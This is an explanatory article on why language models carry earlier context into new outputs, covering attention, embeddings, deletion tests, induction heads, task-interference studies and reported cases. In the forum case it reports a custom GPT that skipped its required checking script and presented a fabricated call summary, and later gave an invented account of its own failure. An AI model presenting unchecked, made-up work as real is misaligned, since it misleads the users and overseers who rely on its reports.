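# Why language models reproduce earlier material when a new input resembles it

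## What it means for a model to match a new input to earlier material

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. Chatbots, summarising tools and coding assistants all run on such models. Much of what the models do well depends on continuing a new input in a similar way to earlier material it resembles. Sometimes the resemblance is misleading, and the model gives the answer, summary or value that belonged to the earlier material.

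In an invented example, a printer company uses a chatbot to summarise support calls. An employee pastes in the transcript of a call about a printer whose pages come out faded, and the chatbot summarises it correctly. The employee then pastes a second transcript into the same chat. The printer is the next model up in the same range, the agent asks the same opening questions, and this caller has also tried switching the machine off and on. The fault this time is that the printer jams. The second summary gives the right caller and model number but wrongly reports the fault as faded pages.

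### Why the first call is still there

Before a model can process a transcript, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. *Understanding and counting tokens*, an OpenAI help page, equates 100 tokens to about 75 English words. Spaces and capitals affect how the text is split, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text, then predicts the next.

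The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces its next word, including earlier turns of a chat and the reply so far. *Context windows*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares it to a working memory, separate from the large body of text used in training. In Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent Claude models, the window holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. Two support calls take up very little of that, so the first one stays in the window.

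OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. A chat model seems to remember a conversation because each new message is supplied along with the earlier ones. So when the model summarises the second call, its input contains the whole first transcript, followed by its own first summary and then the second transcript.

The model has no built-in command to erase any of this. If the employee types "forget the last call", those words are added to the context as a few more tokens. The model may well follow the instruction, but the old transcript is still in its input. Removing it has to happen outside the model. The employee can open a new chat, or developers can have software trim the history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that does this once a prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default. Before the prompt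 reaches the model, the feature replaces the oldest tool results, such as file contents or web searches, with a placeholder. Another feature, compaction, replaces the whole history with a summary, though the summary can still include the first caller's fault.

### How attention weighs earlier text

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, determines how much each position in the text contributes to the computation at the current position.

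At the current position the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Every position it can read has two lists of its own, a key and a value. To score position $j$, the model takes the dot product of the query and that position's key (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) and divides by the square root of the key's length. A high score means a good match. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

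$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A position's share is $e$ to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all positions, so the shares sum to one. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its position's share. The attention share of a longer passage is the sum of its tokens' shares.

Suppose that only three words in the context matter when the model is about to name the fault in the second summary. "Jams" in the second transcript scores 3, "faded" in the first scores 2.5, and a "hello" scores 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 1, so the attention shares are 60%, 37% and 3%. The wrong fault, "faded", gets more than a third of the attention because it scores only half a point less than "jams". Since $e$ to any finite power is positive, no position with an ordinary score gets a share of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues needed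 exact zeros to stop positions from drawing on text that comes after them, so they set those scores to minus infinity, but the formula doesn't do this to a transcript merely because it is out of date.

A 37% share does not mean a 37% chance of writing "faded". A transformer runs many attention operations, called heads, side by side and stacks them in layers with other computations in between. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per attention layer. One head may give the first call nearly all its weight while another gives it almost none.

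### Where earlier material comes from

In the printer chat, the earlier material is in the context. It can also come from the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or from an outside store that the surrounding software searches.

Attention matches a new input to earlier text in the context, partly through induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make what followed it more likely to come next. When the input resembles a text common in training, it triggers much the same computation as that text, without any search of the weights, so the familiar continuation becomes likely. With an external store, software compares the new input with stored texts, usually before the model runs. It then either adds the closest texts to the context or, in a semantic cache, returns a stored answer without running the model.

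To make that comparison, the software usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual similarity score for two embeddings $v$ and $w$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors (lists of numbers) is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near them in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information",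 and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Without the division, frequent words would tend to score higher because their counts are larger.

The same calculation can be applied to the printer calls by counting "printer", "faded" and "jam". If the counts are (9, 3, 0) for the first call and (9, 0, 3) for the second, the dot product is 81, each list has length $\sqrt{90}$, and the cosine is 81/90, or 0.9. The cosine is high even though the callers have different faults, because both calls use "printer" much more often than "faded" or "jam".

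Real embeddings come from trained networks and do much better than three word counts. The two models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. But embeddings measure relatedness, which is a loose notion. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of coffee and a cup, which are closely related but hardly similar. Two related questions may likewise have different answers. The sample search code on OpenAI's page sorts the stored texts by cosine and returns the top three, however poor the match.

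### Reproduction errors and how to test for them

A reproduction error is an output that fits earlier material instead of the current input, and that would change if someone removed the earlier material. Anyone can check the first condition by reading the two transcripts. The second condition is causal, so checking it requires an experiment that removes or changes the earlier item and runs the model again to see whether the output changes.

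The reasoning behind the test is older than language models. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, set out the "interventionist" view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with everything else held fixed. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same idea to prompts: if a part of the context led to a response, removing that part should substantially affect the response. They measure the effect as a drop in log-probability,

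$$\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the item}),$$

where $R$ is the original response and $C$ the full context. If deleting the first call cuts the probability of "faded pages" from 0.6 to 0.003, the first call was doing the work.

Outsiders often cannot see a model's probabilities, but they can sample several answers with and without an item in the prompt and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this with a prompt that asks how many hours a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle takes two people who together place six pieces a minute. The prompt also tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model answered 1 in all five samples. Without the request for hours, it usually answered 60, the time in minutes. Without the puzzle's size and the two people's rates, it gave small, generic numbers of hours.

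In both of those cases, the answer changed because the question had changed, so deletion tests need care. Deleting a whole transcript also shortens the prompt and removes an example of the summary's layout, and either change could affect the output. A more precise test is to replace a detail, for example by editing the first call and its summary so that the printer squeaks, and leave everything else unchanged. If the second summary then mentions squeaking, the detail almost certainly came from the earlier material.

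When deleting earlier material leaves the output unchanged, the result is harder to interpret. The faded pages appear in both the first transcript and the first summary, so deleting only one of these may change nothing. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured this sort of redundancy by testing how much of the full context's benefit a passage provides alone and how much is lost without it. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the passage that one scoring method ranked highest provided 46% of the benefit alone, yet removing it lost only 6%. The model's weights can also duplicate information in the context. If faded pages are a common complaint in the training data, the model might have guessed them anyway, and deletion would then understate the first call's influence.

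The test also requires the investigator to suspect a particular passage already. Without one, they would have to delete each token in turn, which takes as many runs as there are tokens and is slow for a long prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by deleting random sets of sentences and fitting a linear model to the results. In one example with Llama 3 8B, 32 runs were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the output in a context of 98 sentences. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that if the model meets a smoothness condition they call stability, the number of runs depends on how much error the investigator will accept and need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unclear how well this carries over to the largest models. Reading off the attention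 shares would take even less computation, but Millière and Buckner warn against drawing strong conclusions from them, since a head can attend to a passage without that passage driving the output.

When a model draws on an outside store, researchers can easily test whether an answer depends on a stored entry by deleting the entry and asking again. The same test is close to impossible for material learned in the weights, because removing a text from the training data means training the model again. Researchers mostly alter the new input instead, until it no longer resembles a famous text, and see whether the answer changes. This gives weaker evidence about any particular source.

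Several other mistakes look like reproduction errors. If the second summary reports a broken paper tray that neither caller mentioned, and still reports it after the first call is removed, the model has made it up. If the summary leaves out the fault, that is an omission, and there is no borrowed content to trace. The first half of the definition is needed to exclude correct reuse. The second summary may copy the first one's headings, which would also change if the first call were removed, but they suit the second call. Tools that check whether anything in the context supports a statement are poor at catching reproduction errors, because the first transcript does support "faded pages", but for a different printer.

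### Why matching usually helps

A model that ignored earlier text would be far worse at nearly everything. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) observe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that tokens late in a context are easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more text to draw on. The ability to use earlier text also lets a user show a model a few translated sentences and have it translate the next one without further training. Olsson and colleagues argue that matching and copying may account for most of this ability. Their evidence is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

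They also state that such copying works on unfamiliar material only if patterns early in the context are representative of what comes later. Most text meets this condition. A name keeps its spelling from one page to the next, a table keeps its columns, and a contract uses a defined term the same way throughout. The second printer call fails the condition only for the fault. The product range, the agent's questions and the layout of the summary all meet it, so a model would be right to match on those.

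## A wrong summary for the second transcript in a chat

The printer calls are a made-up example, but a user of OpenAI's community forum described much the same problem in a thread called *Custom GPT hallucination issues in my GPT*. The user had built a custom GPT to turn transcripts of support calls into case notes. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own standing instructions and a "knowledge" store of reference files. Its summary of the first transcript in a chat was nearly perfect, but its summary of the second didn't match the uploaded file, regardless of the file's content or length. Starting a new chat fixed the problem every time.

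The GPT's instructions already included steps to prevent this. On each upload, it was supposed to "PURGE all prior transcript data", read the new file and report how many lines of dialogue it contained. It was then supposed to draft a summary under fixed headings and run a script that would reject any summary with no basis in the transcript. If it couldn't read the file, it was supposed to give only an error message. According to the user, the GPT skipped the script and presented the false summary anyway.

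One replier pointed out that "PURGE" erases nothing, as with "forget the last call" in the printer chat. They also said the model can't run scripts, which is too strong. ChatGPT has an optional Code Interpreter that runs Python, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* mentions it among the settings for custom GPTs. Nobody in the thread established whether the user had switched it on.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

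Carry-over from the first job is the obvious possibility, since a new chat removes the first transcript and its summary. But the user doesn't say that the false summary resembled the first call, and someone who had worked on this GPT for over a month would probably have noticed a resemblance.

Another possibility is that the model never read the second file. Uploading a file doesn't always put its text into the context, because the model may first have to use a tool to open it. The best clue in the thread is the user's observation that the GPT spent a long time "thinking" about the first transcript but went straight to a fabrication on the second. A replier suggested that the server was deleting files within seconds, but that wouldn't explain why the first file in every new chat survived. When the user asked the GPT, its output was that the parsing had never happened, but this is weak evidence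 because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what went wrong. Its output also included the claim that it couldn't parse such files at all, which the good first summaries contradict.

The false content might also have come from the knowledge store, where the user had put a sample transcript to show the file's layout, with an instruction never to use it in summaries. Another forum user described a similar problem in *My GPT keeps randomly picking a document in its knowledge section*, where a custom GPT summarised a stored document even when the prompt named the attached one. But the sample alone can't explain why the first summary is always fine, because it is present in every new chat too.

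Finally, the instructions require a subject, a description, troubleshooting steps and a resolution, and a model with no transcript can easily fill in this template by making up a typical support call.

These explanations can be true together. An unread file would explain why the new call is missing from the summary, and any of the others could explain what took its place. That combination fits the user's description best.

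To tell them apart, the user could put a different invented product name in each source, such as "Alder" in the first call, "Birch" in the sample file and "Cedar" in the second call, and see which name appears in the second summary.

| Explanation | Product in the second summary | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over from the first call | Alder | Replace the first transcript and summary with neutral text |
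| Second file never read | Anything except Cedar | Paste the second transcript into the message |
| Content from the sample file | Birch | Delete the sample file |
| Template filling | None of the three | Drop the headings and ask for three key points |

Nobody in the thread reported such a test or posted the false summary, so the cause remains unknown. Nothing in the thread shows that the false text was copied, so this may not be a reproduction error. The original set-up will also soon be difficult to rebuild, because the user believed the account was an Enterprise one, and OpenAI has set December 11, 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces.

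### Old replies in Cursor

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, have reported something closer to copying. In *Cursor dumps parts of dialogs from previous requests*, Eugen_Konkov wrote that once every week or two, Cursor answered an unrelated request with pieces of old dialogue. Cursor's staff replied that they had seen sporadic reports and had a bug on file.

The staff gave a fuller diagnosis in *Agent do not what was asked Codex 5.3*. The user had received a confirmation for their previous request, which was to change the parent of a project ticket. Staff could see from the screenshots that the agent had run the right searches for the new request, but the final message came from an earlier turn. They said the fault was intermittent, appeared more often in longer conversations and wasn't tied to a specific model. They had not yet shipped a fix.

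The model may have written the old reply again, or Cursor's software may have fetched the stored reply and displayed it. Only the first would be an error by the model. The fault appeared across models, which is weak evidence that the software caused it, because different models could share the same weakness. The model's raw output for that turn would show which explanation is correct.

Other Cursor threads show how the surrounding software can mislead a model. In *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, staff described a bug that adds a hidden message after a finished reply, wrongly stating that the reply was interrupted. The model then starts another turn. In *My agent keeps saying it is the start of the conversation*, staff explained that after Cursor automatically summarises a chat, the agent can treat old messages as new ones. They recommended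 an update, but the user found it didn't help and traced the problem to image links pasted from the browser.

Such bugs could look exactly like a model fixating on earlier text. In *GPT 5.5 acted upon stale information/wrong message instead of latest message*, KamilTheDev asked the agent how to reword a rule, but it started repairing file identifiers that it had already repaired. Staff linked this to a known bug as well.

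The strangest report is *Extreme topic change upon return to agent conversation* (2026). A user came back after 15 hours to a chat about failing software tests, and the agent began discussing a motorcycle animation in another language. Cursor staff attributed this to a known bug that mixes up chat context, especially in longer chats. But the user had never asked Cursor about motorcycles, so the topic can't have carried over from the user's own chat, and staff didn't say where it came from.

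### An NHS record with an invented hospital

A case from Britain's National Health Service had more serious consequences. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his mid-20s received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. His medical records included a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps surgeries process incoming documents.

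The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary didn't mention it. Instead it described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, along with Type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs and doses. It named the hospital "Health Hospital" and gave its address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

The address "456 Care Road" looks like placeholder text. Annie may have reproduced a sample letter, or it may have had no readable letter to work from and written a generic one, address included. Searching the tool's prompts and sample files for the address would be a good first test, but Anima didn't answer Nolan's questions. The source of the false text was never established, and nothing in the report links it to another patient.

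An NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error. A staff member had spotted the mistake and begun correcting the summary, then got distracted and saved the original version.

### Experiments on earlier turns

Product reports rarely show the full input, so controlled experiments are a better guide to how much earlier turns affect a model. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested how models perform when a conversation switches tasks. Their five datasets covered news summaries, questions about tweets, the sentiment of film reviews, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and human ageing. They filled a chat with up to six correctly answered exchanges from one dataset, then asked a question from another. They tested 15 switches on four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B). They then compared the scores with those for the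 same questions in an empty chat.

After six news summaries, algebra scores fell by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for Llama and 23% for Mistral. These are relative changes, so the absolute drops were smaller. GPT-4 answered 58 of the 99 questions correctly in an empty chat and about four fewer after the summaries. Mistral started at 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its fall means very little. Some switches improved scores, and Mistral's algebra score rose by 12% after film reviews. When the final task was judging film reviews, only one switch changed any model's score by more than 3%.

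Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the history $h$ shifted a model away from $r^*$, the answer it would have given to the prompt $u$ in an empty chat:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

A positive $\tau$ means that the history made the original answer, $r^*$, less likely. When Llama answered algebra questions after a history of film reviews, $\tau$ was 9.9, which with natural logarithms means the original answer was typically about 20,000 times less likely. But $r^*$ is a whole string of text, and rewording an answer can make that exact string improbable. After a history of other algebra questions, Llama's $\tau$ was 31.5, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4%.

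Summarising two support calls in a row is the same task with different content, not a task switch, and in these experiments repeating the task usually helped. Six earlier news summaries raised GPT-4's summarisation score, measured by overlap with a reference summary, by 59%. But an occasional detail from the wrong article could easily go unnoticed in an average like this, and Gupta and colleagues didn't check for such errors.

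In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) extended the work to images and to GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral. They compared each history of a different task with an equally long history of the final task. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 35% when five text exchanges came before an image task, and by 4.5% when five image exchanges came before a text task.

Kawarada and colleagues suggest that a long run of text locks the models into text-only reasoning. But at least part of the drop in scores came from the model carrying over a style of answering. After multiple-choice text questions, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to one set of image questions grew from 1.7 words to 3.7 on average, and the scoring penalised answers such as "Yes, the leaves are large" where it expected "yes". The comparison history had an advantage because it contained examples of the short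 style. The study didn't include the largest models.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports carried-over content in real conversations with GPT-5.2 and three smaller models. In one conversation, a user had received code for plotting data with UMAP and then asked for code using another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the old code that was wrong for the new code, but it wrote a correct version when the old code was not in the context. This example meets both conditions for a reproduction error.

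The best evidence on how often earlier replies do harm comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on 627 tasks, with each task's instructions spread over several messages. After each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite the last one. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

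That small average combines large changes in both directions. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Results on coding tasks got worse overall, while results on tasks that required calls to software functions got much better. Shorter context doesn't explain the effect, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the original length gave almost the same gain in a subset of 264 conversations. Some of the changes are probably noise. In a related experiment that replaced one reply at a time, Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the largest effects, and only 43 had the same direction in all three runs.

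When Li and colleagues spread the instructions for six kinds of task over several messages, performance fell least on summarisation. This is mildly reassuring for call summaries, but each conversation covered only one summarisation task, so the study did not test whether facts from one transcript leak into the summary of the next.

### How well the remedies work

For separate support calls, the best remedy is to start a new chat each time. The second summary shouldn't depend on the first call, and a custom GPT's instructions load again automatically. The forum user had only two minutes per case and wanted to save time by staying in one chat, but conceded that starting again was "not completely unacceptable". A developer could avoid the extra clicks by sending each transcript to the model as a separate request. The sample file stays in the knowledge store even in a new chat, so it would be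 sensible to remove that too.

Other tasks depend more on earlier turns. Huang and colleagues classified 36% of the later requests in real conversations as self-contained, and answer quality fell substantially when they deleted the whole history before every request. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), every model scored 0% on simulated telecom support tasks when the researchers removed all the assistant's messages, because those messages held the results of its tool calls.

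Summarising the history is a possible compromise, but the evidence conflicts. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with one sentence often led to better answers than keeping it in full. But *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that keeping a summary of the chat increased contamination from a hypothesis already abandoned in the conversation. Both results are plausible, because a summary removes a lot of distracting detail but can also preserve an idea while losing the fact that someone had ruled it out.

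Marking where the input begins and ends is a weaker remedy. Someone replying in the forum thread wrote new instructions that required the transcript to appear between opening and closing tags and told the GPT to treat every message as a fresh session. The GPT then answered that it couldn't read the transcript, because the user was uploading files instead of pasting text between the tags. An error message is safer than a false summary, but this trial didn't test whether tags prevent carry-over, since the GPT never received a tagged transcript.

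Tags could help a model tell two calls apart, particularly if each pair of tags has a different case number. But the first call stays in the context, and telling a model to disregard text is unreliable. *Agentic Context Management* used a second model to work out what the user wanted. When this model could see the assistant's earlier replies, the results were sometimes worse than with no intervention. Telling it to ignore those replies worked less well than leaving them out. Instructions to forget also work poorly in experiments with lists of changing values.

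Checking the summary against the current transcript can catch errors from any source if the check is strict enough. The forum user's script required the two to have only five words in common. The replier's version required every sentence in the summary to share at least one significant word with the transcript, but "The printer produces faded pages" would still pass for the call about the jammed printer, because both contain "printer".

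A better check would require a supporting line from the current transcript for each claim. Software can confirm that the line is in the file, and a person or another model can judge whether it supports the claim. A model used for this should be given only the current transcript and the summary, not the first call. Software can also count the lines in the file and compare the total with the GPT's count, which might expose an unread file before anyone reads the summary.

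The check also has to control what gets saved. In the NHS case, a person found the mistake, but the false summary still went into the patient's record.

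## How induction heads copy text that followed a similar passage

Experiments on whole conversations show that earlier turns can change a later answer, but not how the old content gets into the new text. The route that researchers understand best is the induction head. If a text contains a token A with a token B straight after it, and A then appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next:

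$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

In the printer chat, A could be the heading "Fault:" (treated here as a single token) in the first summary, and B could be the word "faded". When the model writes "Fault:" again in the second summary, an induction head makes "faded" more likely to come next.

### How the two heads work together

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token into the current position. The position of "faded" then contains a record that "Fault:" came before it.

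The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Fault:", its query matches any key that records "Fault:" as the preceding token. The key at "faded" does, so that position gets a high attention score and a large share of the attention. The word "faded" itself hardly affects this score. The value at that position carries information about the word, which the head uses to raise the logit of "faded". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

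An induction head can match on the preceding token only if that token has already been recorded, which normally requires an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never formed induction heads. They then changed the design so that each position's key blended its own key with the previous position's, which provides the record without a second layer. Even one-layer models then became much better at using earlier text.

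The rule works whatever A and B are, so the circuit can copy a made-up product name that never appeared in the training data. It can also copy more than one token in a row. Once the model has written "faded", that becomes the current token, and the head promotes whatever came after "faded" in the first summary.

### When the same words have two continuations

The rule works only if whatever followed A last time follows it again, so it can fail when A has had two different continuations. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) give a worked example in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, which studies how a transformer could imitate ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that often replied by rearranging the user's own words. Letters stand for words. The user's input is "acdecdfbg", and the reply should be "h" followed by everything between "a" and "b", which makes "hcdecdf".

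Suppose that an induction head does the copying by matching the last two letters, and that it uses the earliest match if there is a tie. After the first two letters of the segment, it proceeds as follows:

| Copied so far | Last two letters | Next letter in the input | Head copies | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cd | cd | e the first time, f the second | e | e |
| cde | de | c | c | c |
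| cdec | ec | d | d | d |
| cdecd | cd | e the first time, f the second | e | f |

The head copies "e" where it should copy "f", because "cd" occurs twice and both occurrences match equally well. If it continued, it would repeat "c", "d" and "e" forever. Without the tie rule, "e" and "f" would get equal scores and therefore equal attention, and another part of the model would have to determine which one the model outputs. Matching three letters would fix this example, since "ecd" occurs only once, but a longer repeated string would cause the same problem.

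Friedman and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers on ELIZA conversations to see whether they would learn this kind of copying. The models could instead learn to count positions and copy, say, the fifth letter of the segment, which works however often a string repeats. Models trained on text with little repetition did well on similar text but much worse on repetitive text, as the induction-head explanation predicts. Their attention scores were also higher at a position with matching letters than at the correct position once at least three letters matched. Models trained on moderately repetitive text did best. None of the models had position encodings, which most transformers use to represent word order, and this may have made counting harder to learn.

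Induction heads can make a model wrongly repeat earlier text in ordinary prose. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. After they formed, the model was better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. But it was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model wrongly predicted it again.

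Some induction heads can use the wider context to choose between continuations. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text about seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate bridge in San Francisco. The last sentence returned to the Alamo and stopped at "San". An induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", but one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio".

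The later heads seem to depend on other heads that carry forward information about the surrounding text. When Saanum and colleagues disabled one of these other heads in an experiment with repeating token sequences, the induction head in the next layer still mostly attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context. In the printer chat, heads that carry context could use the word "jams" in the second transcript to avoid copying from the first summary, but this is difficult because most of the surrounding text is the same in both calls.

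### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior because tracing the exact circuit through a large model's weights was too difficult. They fed each model a string of random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens have no familiar continuation, so a model can predict the second copy only by copying from the first. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy and raised that token's logit.

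Olsson and colleagues applied this test to 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, at many points in training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly and early, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of context improved over the same period. They measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4. At a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

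This timing is suggestive, but any other mechanism that needs two layers might form at the same moment. Removing heads is a better test. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. Olsson and colleagues rated this as strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of that gain in these models. They rated the causal evidence for the same claim as medium in small models that also have MLP blocks, the computations between attention operations. They had no removal experiments for their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.

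Later work supports a role for induction heads but gives less support to the idea that they account for most of the copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it tested, and removing the strongest one impaired copying. But removing the MLP block in the same layer impaired it about as much or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

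*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is, such as "give the opposite". In all three types of model tested, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. Induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens in a text, at least when the researchers removed enough of them. These results make sense if function-vector heads supply the task and induction heads supply the content. A summary needs both, and a reproduction error like the printer one is an error in the content.

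A model can score well on Olsson's measure of context use and still copy inaccurately. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained Llama-style models with 162 million parameters and tested them on 50 random strings, each with its own opening. The test then repeated one of the openings, and the model had to supply the six tokens that completed that string. The models' scores on Olsson's measure levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens of training, but their accuracy on the copying test stayed low until 10 billion tokens and then jumped at 15 billion.

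### Copying words and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words by their meaning. They call these concept induction heads, and they call the ordinary ones, which copy one token at a time, token induction heads. Copying one token at a time can't easily explain how a model translates a word or paraphrases a sentence it has just read.

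To find these heads, researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contained random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then took the output of a single head at the position just before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same position in the second.

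A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" at that position. Feucht and colleagues instead measured the probability of "ax", one step further on. If the transplanted output makes "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Each head's score is the average change over 1,024 names and phrases:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \left[P(c_2 \mid \text{transplant}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no transplant})\right]$$

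Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word. To find token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured how much each head promoted the next token. The rankings of token heads and concept heads had little overlap. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word. As a check, they also looked for heads that promoted random tokens two steps ahead. The largest effects were at least three times smaller than for real words and names, so the concept heads weren't just copying several tokens at once.

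They then disabled each type of head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from unrelated documents. The models had to complete a second list of ten words to match a first list. Without the top concept heads, they got much worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the top token heads, they could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. Llama-2-7B could still copy ordinary English words after either change, since either type of head can do it. The results for Pythia were less clear.

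When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama-2-7B paraphrased it. "My poet's fiery orb" became "his fiery orb", for example, and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into a more compact expression meant to do the same thing.

In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the meaning while the rest of the model determined the language.

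Searching for strings shared with the first transcript could miss some reproduction errors. If a concept head carried the fault over from the first call, "faded pages" might come back as "the print is too light", and the search would find nothing. Extending these experiments to a caller's complaint is a guess, though, because they used words and names, which are much smaller units.

### How loose a match can be

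Feucht and colleagues' results concern what a head copies. The passage it copies from doesn't have to match the current text exactly either. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads follow a looser rule, in which A* and B* only resemble A and B:

$$[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a test of one head in a 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line pairs a month or colour with an animal or fruit, and the number shows which combination it is. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination, even though the words usually differed. The same head copied random strings in the standard test, so a head that behaves like a simple copier on random tokens may match by category in ordinary text.

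Induction heads match text loosely partly because of the softmax. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine matches of different lengths. Only full matches count when the attention weights are very large, but with smaller weights some attention also goes to places where just the last token or two match.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured how attention heads in Mistral-7B respond to matches of different lengths, using passages from four novels. Of 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones. But match length alone doesn't determine which passage the heads copy. Oskin compared the 16 heads whose copying best predicted the model's next token with a rule that picks the earlier passage with the longest exact match.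 The heads and the rule chose the same passage only about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads chose a different passage from the rule and correctly predicted the next token, usually by copying a passage that had none of the same words just before it.

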